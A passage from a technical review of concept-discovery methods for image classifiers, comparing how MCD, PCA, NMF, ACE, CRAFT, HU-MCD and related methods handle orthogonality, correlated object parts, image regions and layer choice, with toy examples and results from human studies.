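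A block and a group of single directions can still describe the same space. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways for single directions to represent a continuous feature. A small group can be active together and span the feature, as two directions span the plane of shirts, or each direction can respond to only one part of its range, like a detector for purple. They find a mixture of the two, with redundant directions, although their evidence comes from language models and synthetic data.

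Some features don't need a block of several directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examined features whose values the datasets specify, such as the size of a shape. One or two principal components typically captured at least 95% of the variance for each feature. For example, six different sizes needed about one dimension. Features with discrete values tended to need more, possibly because they are made up of simpler attributes.

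Splitting can also have a cause unrelated to dimension. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the training objective of sparse autoencoders, which treats each image patch separately. Neighbouring patches of the same lawn can then use different directions without any added penalty. Their alternative keeps one direction per concept but adds a penalty that encourages neighbouring patches to share concepts. On synthetic data with known concepts, their method recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On a real vision transformer, the concepts filled whole regions more evenly, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. Several directions for one lawn are therefore weak evidence that "lawn" is multi-dimensional.

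MCD's first author, Vielhaben, has since moved beyond flat subspaces too, and in *Beyond Scalars* (2024) Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues define concepts in vision transformers as clusters of any shape, including curved ones. They tested each definition by measuring how often a layer's concepts matched those of an adjacent layer better than those of more distant layers, as one would expect. Across four transformers and two kinds of vector, MCD's subspaces never did better than plain k-means clusters and usually did worse. The test covers intermediate layers, where the argument for linear subspaces is weaker because non-linear steps follow, so it isn't direct evidence against MCD at the last layer.

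## Does requiring orthogonal concepts merge correlated parts?

A method can let each concept span several directions and still restrict how concepts lie relative to one another. PCA and several other methods put their concepts at right angles. If two parts of an object have similar feature vectors, two orthogonal concepts can't match both, so at least one concept has to differ from its part's vector. Whether the parts then merge depends on which concept differs and by how much.

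### Fur and head at an angle of 37 degrees

The earlier toy vectors for fur, (1, 0), and head, (0.8, 0.6), each have length one, so their inner product of 0.8 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 37°. Suppose half the positions on a dog have the fur vector and the other half have the head vector.

PCA, again without subtracting the mean, first picks the direction with the most energy, meaning the largest sum of squared inner products with the feature vectors. By symmetry, this direction lies halfway between fur and head, at (0.95, 0.32). Both vectors have an inner product of 0.95 with it, so it holds 0.95², or 90%, of the energy. The second direction is perpendicular to the first, at (−0.32, 0.95), which is head minus fur scaled to length one. It holds the other 10%. For two equally common parts with cosine c, the first direction holds (1 + c)/2 of the energy.

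The shared direction is equally strong on fur and head, so its heatmap covers the whole dog. The second direction separates them, with a coefficient of 0.32 on the head and −0.32 on the fur. But MCD's heatmaps show only the size of a coefficient, not its sign, so the second concept looks equally faint all over the dog.

A method can also keep one part and rotate the other. If fur stays at (1, 0), the second concept becomes (0, 1), the direction left over after removing the head's overlap with fur. Suppose the class weight vector for "golden retriever" uses both parts equally, so that w = fur + head = (1.8, 0.6). Its squared length is 3.6, and the fur direction accounts for 1.8² = 3.24, or 90%. If the method had kept the head instead, the head direction would have accounted for 90%.

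If the concepts don't have to be orthogonal, w is one unit of fur plus one unit of head, and the two parts get equal shares. But the squared lengths of the two pieces add up to only 2, while the squared length of w is 3.6. The missing 1.6 comes from the overlap between fur and head and belongs to neither part alone. Orthogonal concepts have no overlap term, so their shares always add up to the total, but in this example that happens only because the first concept takes the whole overlap.

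### The concept-flipping experiment

In their 2023 paper, Vielhaben and colleagues tested orthogonal concepts on real images by comparing five methods: MCD, its orthogonal and k-means variants, PCA, and the segment clustering of Ghorbani and colleagues. They used the same network, layer and ten categories as in their completeness comparison, and the same target of η = 0.5 for every method except segment clustering.

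The orthogonal variant starts from the subspaces that MCD has found. It first keeps the subspace that adds most to the completeness score. It then rotates each remaining subspace until it is orthogonal to all those kept so far, keeps whichever now adds most, and repeats. The number of concepts and their dimensions stay the same.

The test itself, which they call concept flipping, deletes concepts from the picture one at a time:

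1. Assign every pixel to the concept with the strongest activation there. The remainder, which no concept covers, can also win pixels, but the test never deletes it.
2. Score each concept's region in the image by its contribution to the class score.
3. Delete the regions in order, starting with the most relevant. An inpainting algorithm fills each hole, because a grey patch would give the network an unnatural picture.
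4. After each deletion, record the network's accuracy and the share of pixels removed so far.

The segment method gives no relevance scores for individual images, so its concepts that passed the significance test were ranked by TCAV score. Counting pixels instead of concepts matters because the methods produce regions of very different sizes.

If the concepts capture what the network uses, accuracy should drop quickly as concepts are deleted. But the quickest drop would come from deleting a single concept that covers the whole object, and such a concept would be no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also checked whether accuracy kept dropping after the first deletion.

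With PCA and the orthogonal variant, accuracy levelled off after the first concept, so each method had found only one relevant concept. Among the other three methods, accuracy dropped most steeply with MCD. The earlier golden retriever example, in which MCD separated the head from the fur and the two orthogonal methods didn't, comes from this experiment. Four of MCD's five concepts contributed notably to the retriever score, as did all three k-means concepts, but only one concept did in each orthogonal method.

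Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality constraint is unsuited to fine-grained analysis of related features, probably because it keeps concepts from reflecting natural similarity.

### Did the right angles cause the merging?

As in the basketball comparison, PCA's result can't show whether orthogonality merges correlated parts, because PCA's concepts are also one-dimensional. The orthogonal variant of MCD is a much better comparison. It starts from the same clusters as MCD, and its concepts match MCD's in number and dimensions and together cover the same part of activation space. Only the angles between concepts differ, so the rotation must have caused the change.

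However, besides making the subspaces orthogonal, the rotation favoured the first one, which kept everything it shared with the others, while each later subspace kept only what was left. In the toy example, a head position has a coefficient of 0.8 on fur and 0.6 on the leftover direction, so the rule that gives each pixel to the strongest concept assigns the head to "fur". The leftover direction would be stronger only if the cosine between head and fur were below about 0.71.

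Rotating fur and head away from each other by the same amount, about 27° each, makes them perpendicular and avoids this. The new concepts are (0.89, −0.45) for fur and (0.45, 0.89) for head. A head position now has a coefficient of 0.89 on "head" and 0.45 on "fur", so the strongest-concept rule separates the two parts. The class weight also splits evenly between them. Requiring orthogonal concepts therefore doesn't force these two parts to merge, even though their original directions have a cosine of 0.8.

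The fairer rotation also has a drawback, because it makes a position that contains only head seem to contain some fur, which accounts for 20% of its energy. If five parts all had a cosine of 0.8 with each other, only 59% of a part's energy would remain on its own concept. Vielhaben and colleagues mention clustering algorithms designed to find orthogonal subspaces directly, but they tested only the one-at-a-time rotation. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against that procedure but weaker evidence against orthogonality in general.

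The retriever result is also less clear-cut, because at least one method without the orthogonality constraint apparently merged the dog's parts too. Vielhaben and colleagues write that most approaches found a single concept for the dog, yet only two of the five methods were orthogonal. Dropping the constraint made it possible to separate the parts but evidently didn't guarantee it.

Knowing how close the head and fur subspaces were before the rotation would help, but the distance given earlier for MCD, 1.19 radians (68°), is an average over all pairs of concepts. Each pair's distance also combines the angles along dozens of directions, so two subspaces could be fairly far apart by this measure and still nearly share the few directions that are most active on a dog.

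The accuracy curves average over ten categories, from hummingbirds to container ships, but they all come from one layer of one network. The separation of the dog's head from its fur appears in a single example picture. The finding that accuracy stops dropping after one concept therefore has broader support than the finding about the dog's head, but neither is much evidence about earlier layers.

### The PCA baseline and the method called ICE

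The "ICE" results in this experiment come from its PCA version. Most papers use the name for the NMF version, including *FICNN* (2023), a framework for interpreting convolutional networks, and *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), which builds on ICE. NMF doesn't require concepts to be orthogonal, and the flipping experiment didn't include it.

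When Zhang and colleagues developed ICE, they had people carry out a prediction task using concepts from versions based on NMF, clustering and PCA. NMF and clustering both gave more interpretable concepts than PCA (p < 0.001 for each). To explain this, they give a two-dimensional example with a "mouth" concept and an "eyes" concept, in which PCA finds directions that are efficient but less meaningful. One of these directions points towards negative values, which have no meaning if only positive activations represent features. By their account, PCA did worse at least partly because of negative values, so the human study doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality either.

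NMF doesn't always find the right pair of vectors. It rules out "head minus fur", but in the same toy example, fur at (1, 0) and a second concept at (0, 1) also rebuild every position exactly without negative numbers, so NMF could return that orthogonal pair just as well as the true one. In the earlier three-activation example, NMF recovered the true parts because each part left one activation at zero, which ruled out the alternatives.

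PCA also has a reproducibility problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied PCA, NMF and k-means to the penultimate layer of three image models and found PCA highly unstable, while NMF and k-means were the most stable. One likely reason is that PCA's directions are well determined only when their energies clearly differ. If fur and head were equally common and exactly perpendicular, every perpendicular pair of directions in their plane would fit equally well, and PCA could return any of them.

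### What "correlated" can mean

Vielhaben and colleagues describe the retriever's head and fur as correlated regions in feature space. In work on concepts, "correlated" can refer to at least three relations, which don't always occur together.

| Relation | Wheels and windows of a car | Head and body of a retriever |
|---|---|---|
| They appear in the same images | usually | usually |
| They are active at the same grid positions | rarely | rarely |
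| Their feature vectors form a small angle | no obvious reason to | likely, since both are furry |

The right-angle requirement directly concerns only the last row. A network could give wheels and windows perpendicular vectors even if every car picture contained both. A method that requires right angles could then represent each part exactly.

PCA can still merge wheels and windows when it is run on one averaged vector per image, because cars that fill the frame may show more of both. If the two amounts vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8 across images, PCA returns a "wheel plus window" component with 90% of the variation and a "wheel minus window" component with 10%. This is the same split as for fur and head, even though the wheel and window vectors are perpendicular. Running PCA on individual grid positions, as Vielhaben and colleagues did, avoids most of this effect because the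 two parts rarely share a position.

The angle between two feature vectors can also be small for reasons unrelated to what the images show. In a layer without negative activations, two feature vectors are at most 90° apart, and they reach 90° only if no neuron is active in both. A neuron that responds to most images therefore makes their feature vectors somewhat similar.

### The case for orthogonal concepts

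*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) argues that concepts should be orthogonal if people are to understand them. Its method rotates the axes of activation space so that only a few of the new directions are active at each position. Each direction acts as a detector with a threshold. The training objective rewards having few detectors fire at each position, with at least one firing confidently, and penalises detectors that rarely fire.

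Their argument depends on how two concepts are related:

- **Independent concepts, such as "car" and "red".** If the two detectors were less than 90° apart, some feature vectors that count as "car" would inevitably count as "red" too. The explanation would then suggest a dependence between concepts that are independent.
- **Mutually exclusive concepts, such as "car" and "tree".** Angles above 90° would suit these best, but many directions can't all be far more than 90° apart. Even in the best arrangement of 64 directions, the angle between each pair is only 90.9°. A right angle is therefore a close approximation.
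- **Concepts in a "has-a" relation, such as "car" and "car wheel".** A patch that shows a wheel also shows part of a car, so both detectors should fire. Doumanoglou and colleagues state that their method doesn't handle this case and that an orthogonal basis can't cover positively correlated concepts.

Defenders and critics of orthogonality agree about a whole and its parts, but they may disagree about two parts of the same object. Doumanoglou and colleagues count "car door" and "car wheel" as mutually exclusive, since a patch shows one or the other, and would put their vectors at right angles. By the same reasoning, a dog's head and body are mutually exclusive, but the argument doesn't account for how similar their feature vectors can be when both parts are covered in fur.

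To check whether networks already represent concepts in orthogonal directions, Doumanoglou and colleagues used labeled images to train detectors for 660 objects and parts in two networks. The average angle between detectors was 85.7° in ResNet18 and 88.2° in VGG-16, which they take as support for orthogonality. This support is weak because the layers have 512 dimensions, where random directions are also 90° apart on average, typically to within about 2.5°. The average can also hide correlated concepts. The 660 detectors form more than 217,000 pairs, so even if every concept were closely related to five others, those pairs would make up less than 1% of the total and would barely change the average.

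The smallest angles, 45.5° in ResNet18 and 57.7° in VGG-16, are more informative about parts. Two equally common features 45.5° apart have a cosine of 0.70, so PCA would put 85% of their energy into a shared direction. Most pairs are close to perpendicular, but similar pairs like this do exist.

These angles are hard to compare with MCD's or NMF's because a detector points in the direction that best separates a concept from everything else, while a factorisation vector is a building block that the method adds up to rebuild activations. The angle between two detectors can differ greatly from the angle between the building blocks for the same concepts. In the toy example, the building blocks for fur and head are 37° apart. An ideal detector that responds to the head but not to fur must point along (0, 1), and one that responds to fur but not to the head must point along (0.6, −0.8), which puts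 the two detectors 143° apart. The same network can therefore give small, right or obtuse angles for the same two parts, depending on which vectors one measures.

### Do right angles prevent duplicates?

A more practical reason for the constraint is to stop a method from finding the same concept several times. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) train a small network on top of an existing classifier to predict the category from a set of concepts. They add a penalty that pushes the weights of different concepts towards right angles, which encourages each concept to draw on different feature maps.

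On photographs of 200 bird species, the penalty made little measurable difference. Accuracy was 79.4% with it and 79.3% without it. The error in rebuilding the images fell slightly, from 0.171 to 0.161, but the rebuilt images as a group scored worse on how closely they resemble real ones. Parekh and colleagues also favor keeping the penalty because they observed that, without it, several important concepts for a class more often captured the same feature. They didn't count these duplicates.

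The penalty doesn't stop a concept from combining features. On face pictures, increasing one concept learned with the penalty changed both squinting eyes and a beard. A strict constraint doesn't rule out duplicates either. Doumanoglou and colleagues used exactly perpendicular directions, yet several could receive the same label. Their basis scored higher than detectors trained on labels when every direction matching a labeled concept counted, but lower when each concept counted only once. An orthogonal basis can split one concept and fail to represent another because, as they note, using several directions for one concept leaves fewer for others.

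### Separating concepts that people have already named

Orthogonality is easier to defend when the concepts are already known and the aim is to change one without affecting the others. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, started from concept vectors for 40 labeled attributes of celebrity faces, such as "beard" and "necktie". These two often appear together in pictures of men, and their vectors point in similar directions. The method adjusts all the vectors together to minimise

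L = L_concept + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term keeps each vector pointing towards its labeled examples. The rows of C are the concept vectors, so if they have length one, CCᵀ contains the cosine between every pair. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. α sets the weight of the second term.

The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, with only a slight average loss in how well they separated images with and without each attribute. "Pale skin" became easier to detect, while "young" had the largest loss. Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well in one experiment, but much larger values drastically reduced performance because the vectors became orthogonal without representing their attributes.

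Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether orthogonal vectors help in practice. They moved the internal representation of a face in the "necktie" direction and used a generative model to draw the result. The original vector added a moustache and glasses along with the necktie, while the orthogonal vector added mostly the necktie. In another test, they put a fake timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that the classifier learned to rely on it. Removing the timestamp direction with the original vector lowered accuracy on pictures without timestamps. With the orthogonal vector, the classifier did well on pictures both with and without them.

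In this experiment, part of the overlap between vectors came from the example images, so removing that part corrects an error in the estimate. The researchers also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and to 10% of those without. Their original vectors depend on the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. The timestamp vector therefore includes 40% of the box's effect (0.5 − 0.1), even if the network represents the two at right angles. If both effects have length one and nothing else differs, the cosine between the timestamp vector and the true box direction is about 0.37.

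A dog's head is a different case because it is furry. Rotating the head vector away from fur leaves a vector for whatever a head has besides fur. This vector could help add a head to a picture without adding more fur, but it poorly describes what the network encodes at a head position. Named concepts also can't disappear in this procedure, because the labels fix their number and meaning. A discovery method has no labels, so its first direction can represent "dog" rather than one of its parts.

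### Right angles between kinds of attribute

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024), Stein, Naik and colleagues take a position between these two. They group concepts into attributes, such as colour and shape, and each object has one value for each attribute. They argue that concepts from different attributes, like "red" and "sphere", should be roughly orthogonal, but that concepts from the same attribute, like "red" and "blue", need not be.

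The first analysis used labelled concepts in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Each concept vector was the average of CLIP's vectors for images with that concept, minus the overall mean. Colours were roughly orthogonal to shapes but not to other colours. Subtracting the mean produces part of this pattern by itself. If three colours are equally common, their centred averages must sum to zero, so they can't all be orthogonal to each other.

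Stein and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports the pattern, but it assumes that the vectors for combinations such as "red sphere" are randomly distributed in a high-dimensional space. Under that assumption, the pattern follows from averaging and high dimension, and would appear without any learning.

Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction, is designed to have both properties. It searches for a subspace in which the data form clear clusters and takes the cluster centres as the concepts of one attribute. It then removes that subspace from the data and repeats the search on what remains. Concepts from different rounds are therefore always orthogonal, but concepts from the same round can be at any angle to each other.

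The table compares it with other methods on pictures of single synthetic objects (three colours and three shapes) and on bird photographs (three colours and three sizes). The match is the average cosine between a discovered concept and the labelled one. The combination score, at most 1, measures how well a linear model can predict pairs such as "red sphere" from the separate concepts.

| Method | Match, objects | Match, birds | Combinations, objects | Combinations, birds |
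|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 0.992 | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| PCA | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| k-means | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.834 | 0.651 |
| NMF (a variant that allows negative concept vectors) | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.629 |

PCA matches the labeled concepts worst in both sets, yet it predicts combinations almost perfectly for the objects and slightly better than the other methods for the birds. The toy example suggests why, since its two PCA directions preserve everything needed to tell fur from head even though neither direction is fur or head. A method can therefore keep all the relevant information and still give people a misleading list of parts.

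The results for the synthetic objects are impressive, but the objects suit the method unusually well because every colour occurs with every shape. Stein and colleagues also assume a flat set of attributes and leave hierarchies for later work. They represent each image with a single vector, so their experiments don't test whether a method separates parts at different positions in an image.

Their idea suggests another way to interpret the retriever's merged concept. Suppose the network has three perpendicular features: fur, head shape and body shape. A head position contains 0.89 of fur and 0.45 of head shape, and a body position contains 0.89 of fur and 0.45 of body shape. The cosine between the two positions is again 0.8, but now a concept that covers the whole dog is correct, because fur covers the whole dog and the head and body differ only in their shape features.

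A method can't find these three features from pictures of golden retrievers alone, because the two kinds of position span only a plane. It would also need pictures in which the features occur separately, such as a fur coat or a hairless face. Running PCA on one category at a time excludes such pictures. This reading also only partly fits the flipping experiment. The first orthogonal concept was broad, as "fur" should be, but the rest were almost inactive. A full description would also have included noticeable concepts for the shapes.

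### Orthogonality and new combinations

Vielhaben and colleagues reject the orthogonality constraint partly because nothing in training encourages concepts to be orthogonal. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* qualifies this argument. It examines what a network's representation must look like for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. For instance, classifiers trained on red squares, blue squares and red circles should also recognise the colour and shape of a blue circle.

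The proof covers concepts with two values each. It assumes that the linear classifiers are trained with standard gradient descent and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they are trained on. Under these conditions, the vector for an image must be a sum of one component per concept. The vector's change from red to blue must also be perpendicular to its change from square to circle.

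Training makes the shape classifier's weight vector point along the change from square to circle. The classifier's output must stay the same when only the colour changes, so the colour change must be perpendicular to that weight vector. Conversely, if the components add up and their changes are perpendicular, the classifiers generalise to all combinations.

The theorem constrains the differences between values but only loosely constrains the vectors themselves. Adding a constant vector to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both shape vectors leaves every image's representation unchanged. This changes the angle between "red" and "square", but not the angle between the colour difference and the shape difference. The theorem therefore does not support forcing the raw feature vectors of a head and a body to be perpendicular.

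Current models meet the condition only partly. Across several families of general-purpose image models, the average similarity between changes in different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, against 0.32 for an untrained network. Within a single concept it was 0.53 to 0.55. A sum of one component per concept explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation. Models that fitted this sum better also recognised unseen combinations more accurately, but this correlation doesn't establish that the geometry caused the better accuracy.

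It is uncertain how much of this applies to the parts of a dog. The theorem covers concepts that can vary separately and that the network must recognise in new combinations. A classifier that only has to recognise golden retrievers rarely has to handle a retriever's head without fur, so it may represent head and fur together without making more mistakes. Representing them separately is more useful if the classifier also has to recognise hairless dogs and fur coats.

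## How do the layer and the image regions set the size of concepts?

The choices described so far apply to feature vectors that have already been collected. Collecting them requires choosing which layer to read and which part of an image each vector describes. If no vector describes a dog's eye separately from the rest of its face, changing k or the angles between concepts is unlikely to produce an "eye" concept.

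### The regions that each method supplies

MCD and ICE use one vector per grid position, so the layer alone determines how much of the image each vector describes. Other methods cut regions out of the images and run each one through the network separately.

Ghorbani and colleagues' segment-clustering method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), takes 50 images of a category. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three resolutions should capture objects, parts and textures. ACE sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into 25 clusters and keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre.

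These segments limit what ACE can find. Even at the coarsest setting, the average segment covers a fifteenth of the image, so a retriever that fills a third of the frame would normally be split across about five segments. The segmentation also doesn't use the classifier. A retriever's head and neck are similar in colour, so one segment could easily cover both. ACE would then have no example of the head alone, even if the network represents it separately.

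*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) replaces the segments with random square crops. It enlarges each crop to the network's input size, averages the activations over the grid and applies NMF to the averaged vectors. A crop that contains an eye, some fur and some lawn gives one vector for all three. NMF can still separate them if other crops contain them in different proportions, but anything smaller than a crop is always averaged with its surroundings.

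HU-MCD, the method introduced in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, takes its regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and their parts in photographs. It uses SAM's finest division but ignores regions smaller than 1% of the image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, that is about 500 pixels, or half a cell of ResNet50's final grid. The eye of a dog photographed from a few metres away would fall below this limit.

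| Method | Region | How the region enters the network | Smallest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD, ICE | grid position | as part of the whole image | one cell, 2% of the image in ResNet50's last layer |
| ACE | segment of similar colour | enlarged, with grey around it | about 1% of the image on average |
| CRAFT | random square crop | enlarged | one crop |
| HU-MCD | outline from SAM | at its original size, with the surroundings masked | 1% of the image |

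### What padding and rescaling do to activations

Most classifiers take images of a fixed size, and segments have irregular shapes. ACE therefore fills the space around each segment with grey and stretches the result to full size, ignoring its proportions. The grey creates an edge along the segment's outline that wasn't in the photograph, and the network's filters respond to it. Stretching also changes which filters respond, because a filter covers a fixed number of pixels and fine fur at four times its original size looks more like rope.

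Rescaling image regions can usefully group parts that would otherwise be split by size. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE, which rescales its regions, put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. An analyst would want this when cars appear at different distances. Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), which doesn't rescale its regions, returned two concepts for "traffic light" that both showed the body of the light, at different levels of zoom.

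In factory inspection, a small hole may be normal while a large one is a defect. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) designed a method for such images in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*. SPACE cuts each image into a regular grid of squares and keeps the 10% that matter most to the classifier's decision according to a saliency map. It then repeats each of these squares to fill the network's input. This tiling preserves scale and avoids grey padding, but it creates seams between the copies.

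One experiment compared SPACE with ACE on a VGG-16 network that detected cracks in concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks are the only significant feature in the pictures, so the correct concept is known. Each of two SPACE runs found a single concept, cracks, with the highest possible TCAV score of 1. In three ACE runs, 80% of the concepts showed ordinary concrete, and most of those that showed cracks scored close to zero. Taken literally, a score near zero means that cracks make the network less likely to classify a picture as "cracked".

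Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame ACE's segmentation, padding and resizing. They also point out that ACE compares its enlarged segments with whole random images, so the concept vector may partly capture the difference between a segment and a whole image. SPACE also selects and clusters regions differently from ACE, which would explain why SPACE returned no plain concrete. But those differences don't explain why ACE's crack concepts scored near zero, so that result is fairly strong evidence that altering a region can change what its activations represent.

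CRAFT's crops need no grey padding, and Fel and colleagues argue that modern networks handle crops well because their training includes them. But CRAFT still enlarges the crops, and a random crop can cut through something the network represents as a whole. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues make this objection in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* and propose ABC as an alternative. ABC groups the network's feature maps by where they are active and cuts a rectangle around each active area, which gives three to eight rectangles per image.

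In their study, 216 people had to match an example to one of three groups of pictures. They scored 94.91% with ABC's concepts and 69.33% with CRAFT's. ABC also discards incoherent concepts and merges similar ones, which makes the groups easier to tell apart regardless of how the patches were cut, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the crops.

### Why late layers merge the features of a class

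A classifier's last layer has to separate categories using one weighted sum for each. Training therefore pushes the activations for all images of golden retrievers towards the same region, whether the images show mostly head or mostly body. Fel and colleagues say concepts merge because of this process, known as neural collapse.

Suppose one activation responds to retrievers in general, a second to head shape and a third to body shape. A retriever's head then has the feature vector (a, 1, 0) and its body has (a, 0, 1), where a grows from layer to layer. The cosine between the two vectors is a²/(a² + 1), so the head and body become more similar in later layers.

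| a | Cosine between head and body | Share of the energy in PCA's first direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 95% |

The head and body shapes are as different at a = 3 as at a = 1, but they make up a much smaller part of each vector. A method that minimises squared error gains less and less by separating them.

Late layers also merge parts because each position draws on a wider area of the image, so the vector for a dog's ear reflects more of the surrounding head.

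It is less clear how far the merging goes in practice. Fel and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram and one example category, but they don't measure how close the vectors of different parts become. MCD could still separate a retriever's head from its fur in the last layer of ResNet50, so the parts had not fully merged there.

Earlier layers are better for grouping textures and colours, and later ones for grouping objects, so Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a fairly late one as the best compromise. Even at that layer, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts with similarly high importance. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether ACE should have combined them into one "ocean" concept.

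### CRAFT's recursion

CRAFT doesn't commit to one layer for every concept. When a concept from a late layer is hard to interpret, the analyst divides it using an earlier layer:

1. Factorise the vectors of all crops at the late layer, which gives each crop a coefficient for every concept.
2. For the unclear concept, select the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients.
3. Run those crops through the network again, but read an earlier layer, where their features have merged less.
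4. Apply NMF to these new vectors. The resulting concept vectors are the sub-concepts.

The analyst can repeat this with any sub-concept that is still unclear. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary concept discovery is one such step, because it takes images that the final scores group into a category and divides them at the previous layer.

The 10% cutoff is the same for common and rare concepts. If a feature is present in 30% of the crops, the sub-concepts come only from its strongest third and may miss weaker variants. If it is present in 4%, six out of ten selected crops don't contain it. Two rounds of selection leave only 1% of the crops, or 50 out of 5,000.

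The procedure has no rule for when to stop dividing concepts. NMF will divide any set of crops, even one that shows only one feature, into as many sub-concepts as the analyst requests. A concept needs dividing if a person doesn't understand it, so the final level of detail depends partly on the analyst.

### Are the sub-concepts more coherent?

Fel and colleagues tested the recursion on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 laypeople. In the first test, participants saw five crops from one category and looked for the intruder, the one crop that came from a different concept than the other four. Each person did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. In the second test, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups suited it better.

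| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.81% (p = 0.18) | 67.03% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 74.95% (p < 0.001) |

Participants would find 20% of the intruders by guessing, so both levels were reasonably coherent. The gain from recursion was small, less than one extra intruder in 15 for either group. It was statistically significant only for laypeople, but it was similar in size for experts, so there is little reason to think that recursion helps only laypeople.

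The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer but harder to interpret. A sub-concept is a narrower group that contains the crop, so its other members will usually resemble the crop more closely. If the crop shows a red parachute, a group of red parachutes will look like a better fit than a group of parachutes in all colours, and a group of near-identical red parachutes would look better still. The test therefore favours finer division at every step and can't be used to decide where to stop.

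Both tests also change two things at once, because a sub-concept comes from an earlier layer and from a selected tenth of the crops. The experiments didn't factorise the same tenth again at the late layer, which would have shown how much the earlier layer contributes. They support the claim that recursion produces somewhat more coherent groups, but they don't show whether it does so by undoing the merging in late layers.

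The scores also depend heavily on the task. In Ghorbani and colleagues' own test of ACE, 30 people picked out the intruder among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In the later HU-MCD study, which used a matching task, participants answered only 43% of the questions about ACE's concepts correctly.

### Regions that follow human outlines

HU-MCD finds its subspaces the same way MCD does, but it uses SAM's masks on 400 images per category instead of grid positions. To avoid ACE's grey filling and rescaling, it uses layer masking. The network receives the image and the mask, and after each layer the method keeps only values that depend on pixels inside the mask.

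Layer masking is difficult at the edges of the mask, where a filter covers pixels on both sides. The original method fills the area outside the mask with an average of nearby pixels. If the mask fits a car tyre exactly, this can turn the tyre into a uniform patch and erase its shape. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first convolution, which lets a narrow band of the surroundings through. If a mask is larger than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD first shrinks it by the width of the filter, because a mask of the background would otherwise reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

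Grobrügge and colleagues compared the method with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants. Each person saw 15 test images, five per method, with one region highlighted in each. They chose which of five concepts from the same category the region belonged to, and could pick up to three or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The similarity scores in the table compare these descriptions using word vectors, where 1 means identical.

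| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts in a category | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD did significantly better than both other methods on all four measures that the researchers tested (they reported no test for unique descriptions). Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but described different concepts in similar words. This suggests that MCD's matches were so poor because participants could often see what a concept showed but couldn't tell it from the others.

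Comparing HU-MCD with MCD helps show the effect of the regions because both methods use the same clustering and the same kind of subspace. However, the methods also set the number of clusters differently, and HU-MCD highlights regions with sharp outlines, while MCD highlights blurred blocks. SAM learned from masks that people had annotated, so its regions would show recognisable things whatever the classifier had learned. The classifier's activations only determine which regions end up in the same concept. The study is therefore good evidence that human outlines make concepts easier to understand, but weak evidence that the classifier divides images along those outlines.

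Grobrügge and colleagues also ran a version of the concept-flipping test on 50 validation images from each of ten categories. They added a reverse test, which starts from a fully masked image and reveals the most relevant concepts first. When they removed concepts, accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. When they revealed concepts, HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD, though any lead was smaller than in the removal test, and ACE did hardly better than a random order.

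Some of this advantage may come from how closely the masks fit objects. A mask that fits a car closely removes little of the road with it, so accuracy falls after fewer deleted pixels even if two methods have found the same concept. ACE's concepts were also ranked only category-wide, as in the earlier flipping test. The curves include only concepts present in at least 75% of images, so they can't show whether HU-MCD handles rare parts well.

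### The same architecture with different training

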